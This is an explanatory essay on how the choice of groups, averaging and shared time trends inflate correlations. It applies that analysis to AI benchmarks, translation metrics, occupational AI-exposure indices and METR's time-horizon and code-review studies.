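Political scientists often use districts, counties or regions as units. In *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025) reviewed five years of articles in two leading journals. Of 238 articles that used a spatial unit, they judged that 112, or 47%, could plausibly have used another. That figure is the share of articles at risk, not the share that would have reached different conclusions.

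One reanalysis tested two studies with different geographic units, and the results of both changed. The first study had used small statistical regions and linked support for Brexit to import competition and immigration. With larger regions, which other Brexit researchers commonly use, the link with imports was no longer statistically significant in some models, and areas with more immigrant arrivals were significantly less likely to support Brexit. The second study examined how neighbourhoods affect political participation in the United States. Two studies are too few to estimate how common such changes are.

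Lee and colleagues also ran simulations on a grid of 10,000 locations. They gave each location random values on three measures, combined the locations into squares of 4 to 100 locations, and moved the squares across the grid one step at a time. They then compared pairs of the resulting groupings to see if both led to the same conclusion about whether one measure predicted another. In one setting, nearly a third of the pairs led to different conclusions, and in the most consistent setting, more than a tenth did.

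Those figures make the problem look worse than it is. In the main set of checks, every disagreement was about statistical significance, and a small change can move a result across the significance threshold. The online appendix to *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science* shows that the correlations started near zero and moved in both directions, with more scatter among the larger squares. Much of this is chance, because the largest squares leave only 100 data points, and with that many, correlations between unrelated measures typically differ from zero by about 0.1.

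Their main advice is to choose the unit for a theoretical reason and to state that reason. For example, a researcher who thinks party control of town halls affects murder rates in Mexico should compare municipalities, because parties hold that control at the municipal level. They also warn that smaller units aren't automatically better. For AI, this again favours the categories in which a company makes decisions, whatever the correlation turns out to be.

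### Chance with few groups

Lee and colleagues report an almost perfectly negative correlation between population density and the Democratic vote across Idaho's congressional districts, one of the most extreme correlations they report. Idaho has only two districts, and a straight line always passes exactly through two points, so the correlation has to be 1 or −1 unless the districts tie on one of the measures.

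With a few more groups, the problem is smaller but still serious. The formulas in *Investigating the ecological fallacy through sampling distributions constructed from finite populations* imply that if two measures are unrelated, the expected R² across k groups is:

expected R² = 1 / (k − 1)

The table applies this to six groups and to three group counts from AI benchmarks: GDPval's 9 sectors and 44 occupations, and METR's roughly 80 task families. The last column assumes both measures are normally distributed.

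| Groups | Average R² if unrelated | R² that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 44 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 80 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

An R² of 0.4 would therefore be good evidence of some relation across GDPval's 44 occupations, but weak evidence across its 9 sectors. Chance also accounts for much of the spread in Openshaw and Taylor's table. If the true correlation were 0.35, samples of six independent points would often give values as low as 0.27 or as high as 0.7.

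### Task families and deployment categories

Researchers also choose how to group AI tasks. Twelve task families can be sorted into three categories in 86,526 ways. Many of these groupings would make little sense, but several may be equally reasonable.

In this invented example, a benchmark covers three subjects and three formats. Each cell gives the model's pass rate, followed by the share of its work that people accept.

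| | Short answers | Spreadsheets | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 50%, 20% | 35%, 35% | 20%, 50% |
| Finance | 65%, 35% | 50%, 50% | 35%, 65% |
| Software | 80%, 50% | 65%, 65% | 50%, 80% |

Across the nine cells, the correlation between pass rate and acceptance is 0. Grouping the cells by subject gives average pass rates of 35%, 50% and 65% and the same average acceptance rates, so the correlation is 1. Grouping them by format gives average pass rates of 65%, 50% and 35% and average acceptance rates of 35%, 50% and 65%, so the correlation is −1.

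Both results are correct. The model tends to do better at work in the subjects where it does better on the benchmark, but it passes more tests on short answers even though people prefer its reports. A company could use the correlation across subjects to decide which departments should use the model. If it used that correlation to decide which kinds of document to request, it would choose short answers over reports.

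Boundaries can change rankings too. Manley describes work by Boyle and Alvanides on the English city of Leeds, which ranked 56th in Britain on an index of deprivation. With other boundaries it rose to 11th, and with scores for smaller areas it reached third. The difference was enough to decide whether the city qualified for European funding.

Regrouping tasks can change a benchmark ranking in the same way, even if the models' answers and the weighting rule stay the same. Suppose a benchmark has one family of 16 similar tasks and another of 4. Model A passes 70% of the large family and 30% of the small one, while model B passes 60% and 55%. If every task counts equally, A leads by 62% to 59%. Under METR's rule, which weights each family by the square root of its size, B leads by 58% to 57%. But if the evaluators split the large family into four families of four tasks, and each model's pass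 rate is the same in all four, the same rule puts A ahead again by 62% to 59%.

The risk is greatest when researchers choose categories after seeing the results. If scores and outcomes are unrelated, a single set of six categories has a 5% chance of giving an R² above 0.66. Someone who tries ten independent sets has about a 40% chance of getting at least one R² that high, and the best of the ten will typically have an R² of about 0.6. Sets built from the same tasks overlap, so the chance is somewhat lower in practice, but an analyst can easily try more than ten.

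Openshaw, in *Developing GIS relevant zone based spatial analysis methods*, insists that a hypothesis can be tested fairly only if the researcher formed it before seeing the data. By the same reasoning, analysts should choose their categories before seeing the results. He also thinks that analysts should design better zones instead of accepting inherited boundaries, which is compatible with this rule as long as they don't judge the zones by the correlation they produce. For example, an evaluator could group tasks by the skills they require and settle the groups before collecting any outcomes. Existing classifications, such as official lists of occupations, leave less room for adjustment, but an analyst can still choose between 44 occupations and 9 sectors after seeing which gives the higher R².

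## What happens when AI scores are compared at two levels?

Machine translation researchers have long compared the same scores at two levels: single translations and whole translation systems. The scores come from metrics, which are programs that rate translations automatically. Since 2008, a yearly competition at the translation conference WMT has tested how well metrics agree with human ratings. The agreement is usually much better for systems than for single translations.

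### Systems and segments

A system is a program that translates, and a segment is a piece of text, such as a sentence or a paragraph. All the systems translate the same segments, and human annotators mark the errors. In the 2024 competition, most minor errors counted as 1 point and most major errors as 5 (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024, *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*). A segment's score was the sum of its error points, and a system's score was the average of its segment scores.

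*MetaMetrics* (2024) describes the traditional correlation at each level. For the system-level correlation, researchers average each system's metric scores and human scores, then correlate the averages. For the segment-level correlation, they put the metric and human scores for every system's translation of every segment into one list and correlate them. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) reports 12 to 15 systems and 557 to 1,976 segments for two language pairs from 2023, so the system-level correlation uses about a dozen points and the segment-level correlation uses thousands.

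In 2024 the organisers replaced both correlations with measures that compare pairs. The system-level measure is called soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, they calculate one p-value from the human ratings and another from the metric's scores. Each p-value is near 0 if the first system is clearly better on those ratings or scores, and near 1 if the second is. The metric's agreement with the human ratings on that pair is one minus the difference between the p-values, so p-values of 0.02 and 0.10 give 0.92. Soft pairwise accuracy is the average agreement over all pairs.

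For segments, the organisers compare two translations of the same text. The metric is right if it gives a higher score to the translation the annotators preferred, or a tie where they gave a tie. Since metrics rarely give two translations the same score, the organisers count small differences as ties and choose the cut-off that gives each metric its highest accuracy.

The table shows results averaged over 14 language pairs, from *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025).

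| Metric | How it works | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | General language model, asked for a score | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Reasoning model, asked for a score | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | General language model, asked for a score | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Compares meaning with a human translation | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Counts strings of letters shared with a human translation | 0.789 | 0.554 |
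| COMET-22 | Neural network trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | Sees only the original text | 0.509 | 0.193 |

These figures can be read as rates of agreement, but they aren't correlations, so squaring them doesn't give an R². When Lavie and colleagues simply counted how often a metric and the annotators preferred the same system, the results were almost identical to those in the "Systems" column. GPT-4.1 agreed with the annotators on about 85% of pairs of systems, but on only 49% of pairs of translations.

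The order of the metrics changes too. Claude 4 is one of the best at comparing systems but does worse than chrF, a simple count of matching letters, at comparing single translations. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by how well the simple metrics did on single translations and say that explaining it needs further analysis. One possible explanation is that language models often give several translations the same round score. They would then lose credit on many pairs of translations, but the ties would matter little once the scores are averaged.

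### Noise in single ratings

The size effect can't explain the better agreement over systems, because each system's score is an average over the same segments. A more likely cause is that averaging reduces noise. Suppose the better of two systems scores 0.1 points higher per segment on average, but the difference varies from segment to segment with a standard deviation of 1. The better system would then score higher on only 54% of segments. Annotators rated 486 segments for English to German in 2024. If the errors are independent, the better system would have the higher average over that many segments about 99% of the time.

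Human ratings of single translations are noisy. Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics could find "catastrophic" translations, which the first annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a metric finds most of these translations and raises few false alarms. They also tested a second annotator in the same way. The second annotator scored 98% for Egyptian Arabic, where many systems had produced the wrong variety of Arabic, but only 24% for Estonian and 13% for Russian. Catastrophic translations may have been rare in those two languages, which makes a high F1 score harder to reach. Even so, if two people disagree this much about the worst translations, no metric could closely match one person's ratings.

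But part of the gap comes from the metrics themselves. For Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, the second annotator scored 78% and GPT-4.1 only 39%. Someone who chose GPT-4.1 for its 85% agreement on systems would find it less reliable than expected at catching disastrous translations into Bhojpuri.

Averaging out noise therefore probably explains much of the gap between the two levels, but we can't tell from the published results how much, because the two levels use different formulas and Lavie and colleagues don't report how agreement changes with the number of segments. The second annotator's ratings could show how often two people agree on ordinary segments, but those ratings arrived too late for a complete analysis.

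Averaging also doesn't remove errors that a metric repeats on every segment. Some developers tune their translation systems to score well on particular metrics, so those metrics consistently overrate those systems. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's system-level result rose from 0.709 to 0.770, so the original system-level figure had been too low.

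### One very bad system

A single outlier can produce a high correlation across systems. Lavie and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Nitika Mathur and colleagues with warning that outliers can distort Pearson's correlation, the ordinary r.

For example, in the 2024 results, Freitag and colleagues list human scores for 19 sets of English-to-German translations, two of them by human translators. Eighteen sets have average error scores between 1.58 and 5.07. The other, from the system MSLC, averages 13.46 and alone accounts for about 83% of the variation among the 19 averages.

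A metric could correctly give MSLC a very low score even if its scores for the other 18 systems were unrelated to their quality. If its scores were spread out in the same way as the human ones, its correlation with the human scores would be about 0.88, or an R² of 0.78. The metric would distinguish a terrible system from a decent one, but people choosing a translation system are usually comparing decent ones, and it would not help them do that.

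Freitag and colleagues left MSLC out of their calculations, so it did not inflate the 2024 results. Comparing pairs also limits an outlier's effect. MSLC would have been in only 18 of the 171 possible pairs, about a tenth, however bad its translations were. The organisers gave a different reason for dropping Pearson's correlation in 2024. They said people mostly use metrics to rank translations, not to estimate an exact quality score.

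### Metrics that don't assess the translation

The two sentinel metrics in the table are deliberately incomplete. Perrella and colleagues introduced them in 2024 to expose weaknesses in how researchers test metrics. Sentinel-src has no access to the translation, so if it does well, something is wrong with the test.

A metric can do well on the traditional segment-level correlation because some texts are harder to translate than others. Suppose that differences in difficulty account for half the variation in human ratings. A metric that measured only the difficulty of each text, but measured it perfectly, would have a correlation of about 0.71 with the ratings over the whole list, or an R² of 0.5. Yet it would be no help in choosing the better of two translations of the same text. As in Thorndike's invented city, the whole correlation would come from differences between groups, where each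 group is all the translations of one text.

The system-level correlation doesn't have this flaw, because all the systems translate the same texts and hard texts lower all their averages.

Perrella and colleagues recommended comparing only translations of the same text. The competition had already begun to do so in 2023, but it also used Pearson's correlation until the organisers dropped it in 2024. The organisers also added the sentinels to the competition permanently, as a warning.

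Sentinel-src gives every translation of a text the same score, so it treats every pair as a tie. In the 2024 segment-level test, it still agreed with the annotators on 68.0% of English-to-Spanish pairs, because they had rated about 68% of the pairs as equally good. The best metric reached 68.9%, so the test could hardly separate good metrics from bad ones. System-level results for the same language pair ranged from 0.359 to 0.838. Comparing 0.838 with 0.689 would show little about the effect of averaging.

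Sentinel-cand reads the translation but not the original. For English to German in 2024, it still beat BLEU, a long-established metric that compares each translation with a human one, at both the system level (0.822 against 0.736) and the segment level (0.517 against 0.431). Better systems probably write more fluently, so a metric can often identify them without checking whether the meaning is right. For Japanese to Chinese, though, Sentinel-cand did worse than BLEU at the system level (0.610 against 0.740).

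In 2025, the sentinels ranked low at the system level, as they should. At the segment level, sentinel-cand scored 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1, although Lavie and colleagues write that the sentinels ranked low throughout.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Desai and colleagues compared levels in a similar way for AI benchmarks. They first excluded four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model was barely ahead of the median one, and four more because the rankings seemed to depend on whether models used the expected answer format. For each pair of the remaining 48, they ranked the 53 models on both benchmarks and correlated the ranks.

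Items from different benchmarks can't be paired, so Desai and colleagues used another method for the finer comparison, which covered the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong items. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them in two ways. The first estimated a single ability for each AI model across both benchmarks, and the second estimated a separate ability for each benchmark. Both also estimated each item's difficulty.

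The score for the predictions is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. If allowing for separate abilities hardly improves this score, the two benchmarks seem to measure much the same thing.

On average, the two levels agree. Capability benchmarks of the same type, such as two tests of reasoning, tend to rank models similarly, and assuming separate abilities improves the predictions by only 0.012. Safety benchmarks of the same type often rank models differently, and the improvement is 0.032. The largest improvement, 0.062, is between tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they refuse harmless ones. Models that do well on the first tend to do badly on the second.

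Desai and colleagues say that the levels "mostly" support each other, but they don't say how many of the 666 possible pairs agree. They name three pairs that don't, each consisting of a safety benchmark and a capability benchmark:

| Safety benchmark | Capability benchmark | Correlation of ranks | Improvement from separate abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM (bias) | EntityMatching (reasoning) | 0.57 | 0.063 |
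| SGBench-mcq (refusal) | Synthetic reasoning | 0.51 | 0.035 |
| SGBench-mcq (refusal) | LSAT (reasoning) | 0.50 | 0.030 |

For comparison, the average improvement between ethics benchmarks and capability benchmarks is 0.012. The benchmarks in each of these three pairs seem to have a good deal in common when judged by their overall scores, but less when judged by the answers to individual items.

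The disagreement is milder than it looks. A correlation of 0.57 gives an R² of 0.32, so about two-thirds of the variation in one set of ranks is unexplained and could reflect separate abilities. For CALM, the two levels also use different scores. Its overall result measures how biased a model is across demographic groups, while the item-level analysis uses right and wrong answers.

Shared formats may also raise some of the correlations. SGBench-mcq, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark, ranks models more like other multiple-choice tests, such as the LSAT benchmark, than like other refusal benchmarks. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, having the same format predicted a high correlation about twice as strongly as measuring the same thing. The effect was even stronger when an AI model graded the answers to both benchmarks. This could be because the grader gives higher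 scores to a certain style, which would raise both scores of any model that writes that way.

### Why scores rise together across models

The most likely reason capability benchmarks correlate highly is that a common factor raises or lowers a model's results on many tests at once. General capability is the obvious candidate. A larger model with better training data tends to do better at law, arithmetic and programming.

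Release date has a similar effect, because newer models are usually better at most things. Suppose that scores on two benchmarks rise steadily over time, and that release date accounts for 70% of the variation in each. Even if the two scores were unrelated among models released at the same time, their correlation across all models would be 0.7.

Desai and colleagues analysed the 27 models released before October 2024 separately from the 26 released later, to check that their findings didn't depend on one generation of models. The main patterns held in both groups. This makes it less likely that the difference between old and new models fully explains the patterns, but each group still contains earlier and later models.

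Averaging over many items reduces noise, which helps reveal a common factor. If single items from two benchmarks correlate at 0.05 across models, and the items share nothing except this factor, averages over 1,000 items from each benchmark should correlate at about 0.98.

Desai and colleagues suggest a way to remove the common factor but didn't try to remove it themselves. Their results fit this explanation well, especially the finding that tests of knowledge and reasoning rank models so similarly. But we can't tell from them how much of each correlation comes from capability and how much from release date or a shared format.

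The factor also affects tests of other qualities. BBQ is a test of social bias in which a typical item mentions a man and a woman who go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that we can't tell. A model may choose the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore improve a model's BBQ score by making it better at reasoning, without making it less prejudiced.

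### Related models counted as separate cases

Correlations across models usually treat each model as an independent case, but many models are closely related. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. Contributors had made many of these from a few base models by training a model a little further, merging several into one, or compressing one to make it cheaper to run.

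Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication. It makes results look more certain than they are and gives the most-copied model families too much influence. As an extreme example, a leaderboard with 100 near-copies of each of 40 models would have 4,000 entries but only about 40 independent cases. The correlation between two unrelated benchmarks would almost always fall between −0.03 and 0.03 with 4,000 independent models, but between −0.31 and 0.31 with 40.

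Pseudo-replication can raise or lower a correlation. If the most-copied model family is good at one benchmark and bad at another, counting it hundreds of times may weaken the correlation or reverse it. Pseudo-replication more reliably makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

Desai and colleagues have the same problem on a smaller scale, since their 53 models come from 31 families. To estimate the uncertainty of their correlations, they therefore drew whole families at random instead of single models. For a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval widens from roughly 0.27 to 0.68 with 53 independent models to roughly 0.18 to 0.73 with 31.

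Hardy and colleagues also estimated how much different sources contributed to the variation in leaderboard scores. Differences in difficulty between the six benchmarks accounted for about 43%. The contributor accounted for about 9%, compared with 4% for the model's architecture and 2% for the type of tuning. "Contributor" is a rough category that also reflects differences in training data and documentation, so the 9% doesn't measure the skill of the people involved.

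### Is the common factor real?

A common factor need not be an artefact. Hardy and colleagues compared six accounts of how the leaderboard's items are related. They preferred one in which each result depends on both a general ability and an ability specific to the benchmark. The general factor remained when they repeated the analysis with different samples of items, and they conclude that it is real.

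General ability was also closely tied to model size. After the analysis allowed for contributors and types of tuning, larger models had more general ability, and this relation was very stable. Size made almost no difference to the abilities specific to BBH and GPQA, two difficult reasoning benchmarks. Larger models do score higher on such tests, but apparently because they have more general ability.

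A high correlation between benchmarks is not always spurious. If larger models really are better at most tasks, a correlation between law and programming scores correctly describes the models. A company that knows only a model's programming score can reasonably use it to guess how good the model is at law.

There are two reasons for caution. In research on people, the type of analysis that Hardy and colleagues preferred tends to exaggerate general factors, and they say nobody has studied whether it does the same for language models. Some of the more flexible accounts also still fitted well when the researchers assigned items to benchmarks at random, so a good fit is weak evidence that an account is correct.

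A general factor can also hide a negative relationship between two skills. With general ability held constant, models tuned to follow instructions in a chat format did much better on a test of instruction-following but tended to do worse on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Hardy and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between the two skills, but their data are observational, so they can't show that the tuning caused the lower MuSR scores. A buyer who knew only that good models tend to score well on both tests would have no reason to suspect a trade-off.

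The common factor is least helpful for choosing between the best models, because they differ little in general ability. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by their estimated general ability, accounting for size, tuning and contributor. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard, so the overall order was similar. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% of the new ranking.

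## Do combined benchmark scores track real-world outcomes?

Across broad groups of occupations, ratings of which tasks AI can do correlate well with where people use it (R² reaches about 0.76). Across single tasks, the correlation is much weaker, and part of it comes from how researchers built the usage measure.

No published study seems to add up benchmark scores within categories and then use the totals to predict a real-world outcome, though it would be easy to miss one. The size effect that probably explains much of the rise in correlation in London might therefore also affect AI reports, but this is an analogy and not a documented fault. The closest studies use averages instead of totals, so a high correlation in them more likely comes from averaging out noise, the choice of groups, and shared trends over time.

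### From tasks to occupations

Economists call an occupation "exposed" to AI if AI could help with many of its tasks. In 2018 Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans proposed measuring exposure by linking advances in AI to the abilities each occupation requires. In 2021 Songül Tolan and colleagues linked AI benchmarks to cognitive abilities, and those abilities to tasks and occupations. Neither measure involves testing a model on an occupation's actual work.

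In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the tasks in O\*NET, an American government database of occupations, and many researchers now use these ratings. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, 0.5 if that would need additional software or the ability to process images, and 0 otherwise. These scores are GPT-4's estimates of what AI can do, not benchmark results. An occupation's exposure is a weighted average of its tasks' scores.

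Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, compared the 2023 ratings with Anthropic's data on the use of Claude. They also built a new index by having seven smaller models rate the same tasks with the help of news reports and research. The table shows how well the 2023 ratings and the new index each agree with Claude use. It uses the version of the new index that they did not fit to Anthropic's data.

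| Unit of analysis | Number of units | Measure of agreement | 2023 ratings | New index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 3,391 | Probability of ranking a used task above an unused one | 0.766 | 0.797 |
| Tasks with a 2023 rating of 0.5 or more | 1,863 | Same | 0.543 | 0.642 |
| Occupations | 756 | r (R²) | 0.640 (0.41) | 0.662 (0.44) |
| Major groups of occupations | 22 | r (R²) | 0.872 (0.76) | 0.879 (0.77) |

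Guessing would give 0.5 on the task figures, so they aren't comparable with the correlations below them. But the published counts are enough to calculate a correlation. Anthropic recorded use for 257 of the 3,391 tasks, and all 257 had a 2023 rating of at least 0.5. Having such a rating therefore correlates with recorded use at about 0.26, an R² of 0.07. R² rises to 0.41 for occupations and 0.76 for major groups.

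### A usage measure that depends on the ratings

Even the 0.07 may not reflect a real relation. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, who created the usage measure, count a task as used only if Anthropic's records contain at least 100 observations of it and its 2023 rating is at least 0.5. A task with a lower rating counts as unused, however often people use Claude for it. Mouchel and colleagues point out this overlap. If people used Claude equally often for tasks with high and low ratings, the rating condition alone would produce the correlation of 0.26.

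It could also produce much of the correlation at the higher levels. Suppose people use Claude for 13.8% of tasks, regardless of occupation or rating, and the measure then discards use for low-rated tasks. Suppose also that each occupation has 20 tasks, about the O\*NET average, and that 55% of all tasks have high ratings, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points among occupations and 20 points among 22 groups of 34 occupations each. Recorded use would then correlate with the share of highly rated tasks at about 0.52 across occupations and 0.94 across groups.

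The standard deviations are invented, but they show how averaging out noise can mislead, because it strengthens both real relations and those that researchers have built into their measures.

Some of the relation seems real. Among tasks that all have high 2023 ratings, where the condition has no effect, the new index still ranks used tasks above unused ones 64% of the time, compared with only 54% for the 2023 ratings. Mouchel and colleagues also ran a test without Anthropic data, using the classification of tasks as physical or non-physical in *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). The 2023 ratings ranked a non-physical task above a physical one 82% of the time, and the new index did so 89% of the time. So the ratings capture something about the work, though this test doesn't show that people use AI more for tasks with higher ratings.

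### Group size and the choice of groups

Both exposure and usage are averages, so an occupation with more tasks doesn't automatically score higher on either. An occupation's size could still have an indirect effect, because a task that millions of people do will reach 100 observations more easily than a rare one. This would raise the correlation only if large occupations also had higher ratings. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) found that no usage-based measure had a rank correlation above 0.33 with employment across the 22 major groups, which suggests that the number of workers has limited influence.

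The choice of groups probably matters more. The 22 major groups put similar occupations together, so office jobs are mostly grouped with other office jobs, and building trades with other building trades. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) shows how large the effect of this can be, although its outcome is working conditions, not AI use. Among 754 occupations, those with higher exposure had lower scores for dull, dirty and dangerous work. With ratings from a language model, the coefficient was −0.674 across all occupations but −0.350 within major groups. With the measure from Felten, Raj and Seamans, it weakened from −0.793 to −0.528. Between a third and a half of the association therefore came from differences between groups. Mouchel and colleagues don't report the same comparison for Claude use, so we don't know how well exposure predicts Claude use within a group.

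They warn that the figures for 22 groups are imprecise. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.71 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.872. A shared time trend can't explain the correlation, because each group has only one usage figure, for a single period.

The correlation between the 2023 ratings and Claude use across occupations also depends on how tasks are scored. It is 0.640 when tasks that need additional software or image processing score 0.5, 0.511 when they score 0, and 0.582 when they score 1. Mouchel and colleagues regard this score as a judgment that data can't determine, about how much unrealised potential should count.

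### Other evidence on use and wages

Microsoft data provide a check independent of Anthropic's measure. Tomlinson and colleagues analysed 200,000 conversations from 2024 with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. They classified each conversation by the work activities involved, then scored each occupation on whether people used Copilot for its activities, how often Copilot completed the task, and how much of each activity it could help with. These scores correlated at 0.73 with the 2023 ratings (R² = 0.53), with larger occupations weighted more heavily.

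This is better evidence of a real relation, because low ratings did not exclude any conversations. But Tomlinson and colleagues give no correlation for single activities. They also built every occupation's score from the same list of 332 activities, so occupations with similar work share much of their scores. The data contain fewer independent cases than occupations.

Studies of individual workers find a weaker link. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) compares the exposure of 5,762 workers' occupations with whether the workers said they used AI. The probability of use was about 23 percentage points higher in the most exposed occupation than in the least exposed. The difference fell to 15 points when the analysis controlled for workers' use of other technology, such as decision-making software, so about a third of the apparent link to AI reflects computer-based work in general. If between 10%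 and 90% of the workers used AI, a 23-point difference corresponds to an R² of less than about 0.05.

The correlation between AI exposure and wages depends heavily on how researchers weight occupations. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports correlations of 0.27 to 0.54 (R² of 0.07 to 0.29) between AI exposure and the logarithm of median wages across detailed occupations. Tomlinson and colleagues weighted occupations by employment and found a correlation of only 0.13 (R² of 0.02). They suggest that some earlier studies found a strong link partly because they gave an occupation with few workers as much weight as one with millions.

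A larger unit doesn't guarantee a strong correlation either. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) scores 35 skills on an index called SAFI and compares each score with how closely that skill's importance tracks AI exposure across 744 occupations. The correlation was −0.196 (R² = 0.04), which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The paper treats the negative sign as meaningful because a rank correlation was also negative, but both correlations use the same 35 points, so their agreement adds little evidence.

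### Links with employment

Massenkoff and McCrory combined the 2023 ratings with data on Claude use and found that the combined measure predicted the US government's projections of job growth by occupation, while the ratings alone did not. Because these projections are forecasts, the finding doesn't show that AI has changed employment.

Yin and Ogut argue that much of the link comes from who uses Claude. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of American employment but account for 32% of consumer conversations and 52% of business use. When Yin and Ogut replaced each occupation's share of conversations with its share of the workforce, the difference in projected growth associated with one standard deviation more exposure shrank by almost half, from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points.

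They also studied actual employment, using 13.1 million yearly records of individuals from 2015 to 2024. They changed only the source of the usage data, keeping the ratings and statistical method the same. Consumer and business data from Anthropic gave estimates with opposite signs. Even among consumer releases, the estimated fall in employment per standard deviation of exposure nearly doubled, from 0.12 percentage points with the earliest data to 0.22 with the latest.

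Programmers may use Claude so much because it helps them more than it helps other people. If so, replacing their share of conversations with their share of jobs could remove part of the exposure that the measure should capture. Yin and Ogut partly allow for such problems by treating the original and corrected estimates as the ends of a range. Still, the relation changes sign depending on which product people use, so it can't be a fixed property of occupations.

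### Task length and success

METR's work on time horizons uses test results instead of ratings. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Across tasks, the R² between the logarithm of human time and models' success rates is about 0.8. Human time is a property of the task, not a result of using AI, so this correlation helps explain what makes tasks hard for models but doesn't directly measure how useful the models are.

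Kwa and colleagues ran 16 models about eight times on each of 170 tasks, so a task's success rate can average about 128 attempts. Group size can't have raised the R², because these are rates rather than counts. The square-root rule for weighting task families also limits how much large families affect the models' scores.

Averaging over models raised the R² by reducing noise. Kwa and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' results on the tasks. Given that correlation, and if the models' success rates are about equally spread out, an R² of 0.8 for the average over 16 models implies about 0.6 for a typical single model. That is still a strong relation, but it already averages eight attempts per task, so the R² for single attempts would be lower.

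The range of tasks also affects the R². The suite includes 66 tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, and 7 research tasks that all count as eight hours long. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates between the tasks of under a minute and the longer ones, which come from a different collection. Some of the R² therefore comes from comparing one collection with another. Because difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian conclude that progress from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

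How long a task takes people also depends on who does it. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks for "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could still be slower on the full range of work that software engineers do.

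### Shared trends over time

METR is best known for its chart of time horizons against model release dates. In the data up to early 2025, the time horizon doubled about every 207 days. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the method does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so it does not build in the growth.

But such steady growth makes it easy to find spurious correlations with outcomes outside the test, just as release date can make two benchmarks correlate. If the date accounts for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons and 90% of the variation in the logarithm of AI companies' revenue, the R² between the two would be about 0.86 even if they had nothing else in common. Consumer prices have also risen since 2019, so they might correlate with time horizons nearly as strongly as revenue does.

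Two measures can also share a trend but grow at very different rates. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and again found exponential growth. The time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Two series that both grow exponentially have a correlation close to 1 on a logarithmic scale, even if one doubles twice as fast. Someone who used one series to forecast the other a few years ahead could be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

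### Code that passes the tests

Evidence about single pieces of work is harder to collect, because people have to judge each one. METR (2026) collected such evidence for SWE-bench Verified, where automated tests decide whether a model has solved a problem. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects. The changes came from five models and covered 95 problems.

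The models passed the tests on about 56% of their attempts, but the maintainers would have accepted only about 21%. To see how strict the maintainers were, METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of these. After METR adjusted for this, the pass rate was still about 24 percentage points higher than the acceptance rate. Some of the rejected changes had only stylistic faults, while others broke something or did not fix the problem.

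METR does not report a correlation, but we can estimate one from its figures. If maintainers would reject every change that fails the tests, the correlation between passing and acceptance across single changes is about 0.46, an R² of 0.21. With METR's adjustment for strictness, the R² would be about 0.35, so noisy decisions partly explain why the correlation is weak. METR checked the assumption on 27 problems where AI changes had failed the tests, and maintainers accepted a failed change for only one. OpenAI cautions that tests can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. If so, maintainers might accept more of the failed changes, and the correlation would be lower.

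Pass rates can overstate how much of a model's code maintainers would accept, even when the two rates are highly correlated. If maintainers accepted exactly half of each model's passing changes and no others, pass rates and acceptance rates would correlate perfectly across models, but a model that scored 60% would have only 30% of its changes accepted.

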